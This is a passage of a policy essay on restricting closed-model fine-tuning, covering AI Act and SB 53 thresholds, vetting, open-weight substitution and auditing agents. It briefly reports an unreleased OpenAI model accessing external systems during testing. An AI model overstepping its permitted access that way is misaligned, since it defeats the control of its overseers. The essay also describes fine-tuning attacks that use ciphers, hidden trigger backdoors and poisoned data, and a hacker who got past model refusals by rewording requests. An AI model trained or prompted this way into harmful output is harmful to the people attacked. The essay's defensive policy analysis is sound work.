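Anthropic is most explicit about modified models when it discusses theft. For more dangerous abilities, it recommends making it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe through stolen or modified weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similarly justified protecting weights on the grounds that someone who obtains them may be able to remove a model's safeguards. These passages concern thieves and malicious insiders, whereas a fine-tuning customer has permission to modify the model and never receives the weights.

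In October 2024 Anthropic described a tiered system in which it could adjust safeguards for some partners, for example for safety testing, after judging their trustworthiness and the benefit of their proposed use (Anthropic, 2026). The plan concerned filters and access controls, not training, but Anthropic could use the same review for fine-tuning if it ever offered it again. The framework also makes a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for reviewing major contracts such as deployment partnerships. That review would presumably cover a future agreement to sell Claude fine-tuning through AWS.

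Separately, a developer that sells fine-tuning should assume in its risk tests that an attacker can fine-tune the model, because testing only the ordinary model would miss abilities that refusals hide or that extra training brings out. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* acknowledges that fine-tuning for a particular field may bring out more of a model's abilities.

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document. The *Preparedness Framework* explains that the revision focuses on the safeguards OpenAI expects to need for more capable future models.

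The timing counts against safety as the main motive. OpenAI loosened this requirement the same month it released GPT-4.1, and one month before it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to verified organizations. If OpenAI had mainly been worried about customers' fine-tuning, it would more likely have tightened its tests as it opened stronger models and a new fine-tuning method. It continued to check tuned models for 13 categories of harmful content, but those checks cover everyday misuse, while the framework concerns severe harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. OpenAI still assesses some of its own specially trained variants, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for severe risks.

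Anthropic used to specify how much computing power its testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. In October 2024 it replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected from potential adversaries. Under such a standard, testers would have to fine-tune a model if its customers could. In the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic asks for a strong overall argument that the risk is low and does not prescribe particular tests.

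OpenAI's rules may soon change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing. That incident involved OpenAI's control of its own models, not customers' fine-tuning.

### Does European law require restricted access?

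The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include every closed model that customers have been able to fine-tune since GPT-4. Providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

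A customer that fine-tunes such a model could in principle become a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. As an indication, the Commission uses computing power:

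computing for the modification > 1/3 × computing for the original training

A customer usually cannot know how much computation was used to train a closed model. In that case, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold as one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

The law firm would come nowhere near this. Three passes over its 600 leases amount to 5.4 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the model had a trillion parameters, the job would take

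6 × 10^12 × 5.4 million ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 operations

The threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 100,000 times higher. Even one pass over Harvey's 10 billion tokens of case law by a model of that size would amount to less than 2% of that threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a customer that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data, not the entire model. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

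The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by the developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. GPT-5.6-Cyber would therefore count as part of the model OpenAI started from, and OpenAI's existing duties would cover it.

None of this requires a provider to refuse fine-tuning or limit it to approved customers. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and it can reasonably include customers' fine-tuning in the assessment. It could respond with screening, tests of finished models or an approval process.

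The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines on August 2, 2026, about three months after OpenAI announced its withdrawal, and a company might have closed a marginal service to avoid the extra paperwork. But providers of models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, have until August 2027 to comply, and OpenAI will shut both models down seven months before that. OpenAI also withdrew the service worldwide, although it could have closed it only in Europe. Microsoft lists Sweden among the places where customers can train GPT-4o mini, and Google trains customers' versions of Gemini at a European location.

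### What does California's law say about fine-tuning?

California enacted its main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*), in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

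The law also defines deployment to include making a model available to others for modification, so a company that offered fine-tuning of a frontier model would be deploying it. By the time it offered fine-tuning, the company would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework.

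A customer that fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself, which is over a million times as many as in the law firm's job.

It is less clear whether every customer's tuned version requires a new report. Developers have to publish one when they deploy a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law leaves them to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts. If every small fine-tuning job counted, the paperwork would make a self-serve business impractical. A developer could reasonably decide to count a variant trained to write exploits but not one trained to check leases.

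The law's incident reporting requirement is also narrow. A developer must report unauthorized access to or modification of a model's weights if it causes death or injury, but a customer who pays for fine-tuning has authorization. Harm from a tuned model could still be reportable if it was catastrophic, meaning that one incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from a tuned model that misled a law firm about its leases would be far below that threshold.

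SB 53 regulates disclosure and does not require restricted access. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU's code of practice. This was three weeks after it announced the end of self-serve fine-tuning, but the timing is weak evidence of a legal motive. OpenAI's email to customers gave other reasons, and the company later released stronger models in California that are subject to the same law.

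Laws in New York and Illinois also center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

California may go further, although no state law yet sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside AI companies, and emergency shutdown powers. On November 18, the state announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If a future law required independent verification of each substantially modified model, a provider could afford to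 verify one cyber variant shared by thousands of users, but probably not thousands of variants with one customer each.

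## Do the restrictions reduce risk?

Limits on fine-tuning may make AI safer even where a company adopted them to save money. How much they help depends on how the harm would arise. A customer may want a harmful model, an honest customer may accidentally weaken a model's safety behavior, or an outsider may take over a trusted customer's account or tamper with that customer's training data.

### Malice, accident and compromise

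Vetting is most useful against malicious customers, because the provider can turn them away before they train anything. Later checks depend on recognizing a harmful fine-tuning job, which a careful attacker can make very difficult. Egler and colleagues tested their auditing agent on eight attacks in which each training example looked harmless on its own. One attack taught the model a cipher. The tuned model seemed fairly safe when asked in plain English, but gave bomb-making instructions when asked in the cipher. Another attack made the model misbehave only when a message contained a secret trigger phrase. In one example, the model gave harmful answers to 4% of ordinary questions and 57% of questions with the trigger.

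Restricting the fine-tuning method does less against such a customer. Writing a grader takes more skill than uploading bad examples, but the customer can hide harmful intent in a grader just as well. Restricting the choice of model is more useful, since an attacker who can train only an old or small model gets a less dangerous result even if every check fails.

Vetting customers does not prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety behavior by accident. A reviewer vetting the law firm would find a real business with a sensible purpose, and would be right to approve it. Screening its 600 leases would find nothing wrong either. The provider can reduce the risk during training, for example by using a lower learning rate or adding examples of refusals to the training data, but it has to test the finished model to find out whether safety behavior has weakened. If the model fails, an honest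 customer will usually cooperate, so the provider can explain what failed and help fix it.

An outsider who takes over a vetted account can benefit from the earlier review, because the provider already trusts that customer. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's practices. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

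Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, says access to the model is restricted to secure partner and vendor environments. Outsiders reportedly got in through a vendor's environment. They used the model without fine-tuning it, and reportedly not for cyberattacks, but a restricted fine-tuning service would have the same weak point.

Stolen passwords and keys create a similar problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let software use an AI service, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If a stolen key also allowed training jobs, the thief could create a harmful model in the victim's name. Hardware security keys for staff and alerts about unusual jobs would help more than rechecking the company's registration papers.

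An attacker might also tamper with the data without touching the account. One of the eight attacks hid harmful examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset, where they made up 1% of the total. For the law firm, that would be six of 600 leases. The auditing agent usually missed this attack when it sampled individual examples, but caught it after other AI models had summarized the entire dataset.

Keeping the strongest models out of fine-tuning reduces the possible damage in all three cases, because it works even if nobody recognizes an attacker or a bad dataset. It is also the least selective restriction, since it prevents every honest customer from fine-tuning those models too.

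### What vetting and testing leave behind

Which restriction helps depends on whether a provider is worried about deliberate misuse or accidental damage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 customers apply to fine-tune a model. Five are malicious, 200 are honest but would damage the model's safety behavior by accident, and 795 would do no harm. Vetting stops four of the five malicious applicants and none of the 200. Testing the finished models catches 150 of the 200, but the malicious customers know how the tests work and get past them.

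Each accidentally damaged model counts as one unit of harm. The last two columns give the total harm if a malicious model is 10 times or 1,000 times as harmful.

| Measure | Malicious models left | Damaged models left | Total harm at 10 times | Total harm at 1,000 times |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | 5 | 200 | 250 | 5,200 |
| Vetting | 1 | 200 | 210 | 1,200 |
| Testing | 5 | 50 | 100 | 5,050 |
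| Both | 1 | 50 | 60 | 1,050 |

Vetting removes four malicious models and testing removes 150 damaged ones. Vetting therefore prevents more harm than testing if one malicious model does more than 37.5 times as much harm as one damaged model.

For an ordinary model, H could easily be below that. A tuned GPT-4.1 that writes phishing emails does some damage, but criminals can write those emails without it. The harm from accidental damage also varies a lot. If the law firm's model has become willing to explain shoplifting, nothing happens unless somebody at the firm asks. But a weakened model that talks to thousands of people in a public service could hurt a vulnerable person.

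For a model that can break into well-defended computer systems, H could be in the thousands, and letting in even one attacker would do more harm than all the accidents combined. OpenAI's practice fits this reasoning. The company relied on automated tests for GPT-4o, but it reviews the people who apply for its cyber models.

The table leaves out a fifth option, closing the service. That would eliminate both kinds of harm on the provider's servers, but 795 harmless customers would lose a product they wanted, and some of the harm would move elsewhere.

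### Can refused customers train an open model instead?

A customer who is refused access to fine-tuning can download a model with public weights and train that instead. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, cites the availability of such models to argue against restricting access to models in general. Uren says ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and would rather have governments strengthen their defenses.

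Fine-tuning an open model used to require specialists and a lot of hardware. Thinking Machines now sells a service, Tinker, that handles much of this. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), customers write short Python programs, and the company schedules the jobs, assigns the chips and saves copies of the model during training. When it launched in October 2025, Tinker could train models as large as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it became generally available that December and added Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

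In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its own open model, Inkling, and offered it on Tinker the same day. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on customization rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company used data generated by another Kimi model in the last phase of Inkling's training. Willison quotes the company acknowledging that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed, but is a good base for fine-tuning.

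Thinking Machines can refuse a job or close an account, as OpenAI can. But Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* notes that Tinker lets users download the checkpoints they have trained. An adapter for Qwen, unlike one for a closed model, works on any suitable computer because the base model is public, and Thinking Machines could not monitor its use there.

How much a customer loses when refused access depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a public closed model had first matched each open model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks.

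| Open model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 4, 2026 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 1, 2026 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, while the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can complete, and cites an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) judge Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, capable of many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money. All these figures compare models that customers can use, and as Raschka points out, the developers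 may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

These figures make the objection very strong for ordinary fine-tuning. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released in early September 2026. By Raschka's method, every earlier public closed model scored lower, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which Microsoft still offers for fine-tuning. If Microsoft refuses a customer access to GPT-5, that customer can fine-tune a stronger open model instead. A US company that doesn't want a Chinese model can use Ergo, which also beats GPT-5 on this index.

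The size of the largest open models is still an obstacle for attackers. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill about three terabytes of memory, so an attacker would have to rent a cluster of chips from a company that might ask questions or keep records. Smaller open models run on ordinary machines but are less capable.

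Some misuse cases support Uren. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort relied on AI models, especially Chinese ones, that the operators ran on their own computers.

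Replacing a tool still takes time and effort. In the same newsletter, Uren writes that police raids on malware services forced the services' criminal customers to rework their methods. Uren compares such raids to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back. Refusing to fine-tune a model could cause similar delays, but only for attackers who had no equally good open model ready.

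Substitution also reduces the benefit of vetting in the earlier calculation. If the four attackers whom vetting stops do 90% as much harm with an open model, refusing them prevents only 4 × 0.1 × H units of harm. When H is 1,000, that is 400 units instead of 4,000. H must now be above 375, ten times the earlier threshold, for vetting to do more good than testing.

### Capabilities that open models lack

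The main reply to the substitution objection is that an average score can hide large gaps in particular skills. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at its release. But in July 2026 the AI security institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, and *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), includes a test in which a model must develop a complete working exploit from a known flaw.

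An attacker who has to switch from a leading US model to Kimi K3 loses a good deal of hacking ability. Letting customers train the refusals out of GPT-6.2 Astra would give them capabilities that no open model offers, whereas doing the same with GPT-4.1 would not.

Moonshot has tried to preserve part of this gap. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. How long the reduction lasts depends on how Moonshot did it. If the model never learned the skills, an attacker would have to teach them from scratch. If it learned them and was then trained to withhold them, a modest amount of fine-tuning might restore them, as it did with the answers GPT-3.5 Turbo had been trained to refuse.

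The gap between open and closed models is narrower for some other dangerous tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic tested open models on simulated intelligence work and weapons development. The open models typically scored between its mid-range Sonnet models and its strongest Mythos-class models, and often reached levels that Anthropic considers concerning. Restrictions on closed models therefore reduce risk less in these fields.

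Even where a restriction works, it mainly gives defenders time to prepare. If open models reach a dangerous capability four months after closed ones, the benefit depends on what defenders do in those four months. Mozilla used its early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Once users have installed those patches, an attacker with an equally capable open model can no longer exploit the flaws. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is about as dangerous four months later, unless governments have used the time to prepare.

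The argument also implies that providers should loosen a restriction when open models catch up. Microsoft still approves each customer for GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning, although anyone can now fine-tune a better open model. The approval may have other purposes, such as rationing chips, but it can't be preventing much misuse.

### The record of misuse

There seems to be no well-documented case of someone misusing a closed model they had fine-tuned through its provider. Known cases of misuse mostly involve ordinary accounts and standard models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that ran a romance scam, which probably had hundreds of victims a month. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*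 (October 2026) covers influence campaigns that used invented journalists and a fake think tank.

Anthropic's report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, in areas from fraud and surveillance to weapons. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample. However, a criminal's use of their own fine-tuned model would also have been notable.

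Providers' limits probably don't explain the lack of cases. Any paying OpenAI customer could fine-tune GPT-4o from August 2024 until May 2026, so excluding customers cannot explain why no case emerged in those years. Data screening and tests of finished models may have stopped some attackers, but all eight attacks that Egler and colleagues used got through.

Low demand is a better explanation, because criminals have been able to get what they want by asking. Uren describes a hacker without much skill who used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the work was an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got around each flag by rewording the request. Someone who can do that has little reason to prepare a training set, pay for a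 fine-tuning job and leave the evidence on OpenAI's servers. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data on misuse had used AI to write malware.

Some cases could also go undetected. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Anthropic also could not see the tuned versions of Claude 3 Haiku on AWS. A model using a secret cipher would produce text that looks like nonsense or bad poetry, which an automated filter might well ignore. OpenAI has also found that attackers increasingly use several AI models for one operation, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of it.

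The record so far is weak evidence of what would happen if providers opened their strongest models to fine-tuning. Newer models can be harder to jailbreak with prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, carried out almost none of the advanced requests in OpenAI's cyber test. The more reliably a model refuses, the more an attacker gains by training the refusals away, so demand for harmful fine-tuning could grow as prompting stops working.

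### Alternatives to exclusion

Providers could admit more customers if they were better at recognizing harmful models. The best-measured proposal for doing this is an auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues. One of the three researchers, John Schulman, works at Thinking Machines, which faces the same problem on Tinker. They tested which abilities the agent needed. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models in which the agent flagged the model, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.

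| What the agent could do | Harmful models caught |
| :--- | :--- |
| Question the model before and after training | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read individual training examples | 23.1% |
| Read and summarize the data, question both models, tailor the harmful requests and run code | 56.2% |

The agent detected almost none of the attacks when it could question the finished model but not see the training data. It had to find the cipher or trigger in the training file before it could ask the right question. Providers are well placed to run this check because they hold both the data and the model. An outside tester who can only send prompts would miss most of these attacks.

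The detection rate is the share of audits that caught an attack, and the researchers audited each model 20 times. With the full set of tools, the agent caught all eight attacks at least once, so repeating the audit should help. In another experiment, a second agent that could only read examples and question the models was given the results of ten earlier audits and could then investigate further. It caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms. A single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%. The improvement requires at least ten times as many audits, which would add to the cost of every training job.

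Among the invented 1,000 customers, the full audit would flag about three of the five attackers and ten of the 995 honest customers. Most of the flagged customers would be innocent, so blocking them automatically would be unfair, but staff could review 13 cases by hand. The law firm would not want strangers reading its leases, though it might agree if the alternative was losing the model. Allowing 5% false alarms would be worse, because the agent would still catch about three attackers but would flag about 50 honest customers.

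A provider could also combine audits with vetting. If their errors were independent, vetting would let through one attacker in five and the audit would miss 44% of those, leaving an average of 0.44 attackers per 1,000 customers. They probably aren't, because someone skilled enough to deceive a reviewer may also know how to hide a harmful dataset. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their own agent with misleading training data, but they expect a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

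Some researchers examine the changed weights instead of the data. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports that harmful supervised training leaves a detectable trace in the changes to a model's weights. It cites a study by Roi Paul that found the mathematical structure of an adapter predicted whether the model would comply with harmful requests. This would suit closed models, because the provider keeps every customer's adapter and could check it without anyone reading confidential files. To be reliable enough for providers to use, it would have to catch ciphers and hidden triggers with few false alarms.

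Other proposals try to limit or repair the damage. *Surgery* (2026) assumes that a provider cannot separate the harmful examples in a customer's file from the good ones, and looks for ways to reduce their effect. It argues that the provider, which trains and hosts the model, is entirely responsible for safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes repairing a tuned model with a single example, because adding safety data during training takes large, carefully chosen datasets and a lot of computing power. A repair that needs so little data and computing power would be most useful for the 200 accidental cases. The provider could apply it to every tuned model, whatever the customer wanted, but one example in plain English might not undo behavior that appears only in code.

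These measures work only on models that a provider trains or hosts. If the law firm fine-tunes an open model on its leases, using its own computers instead of OpenAI, it may get a better lease checker, but nobody will test the model for weakened safety behavior unless the firm does.
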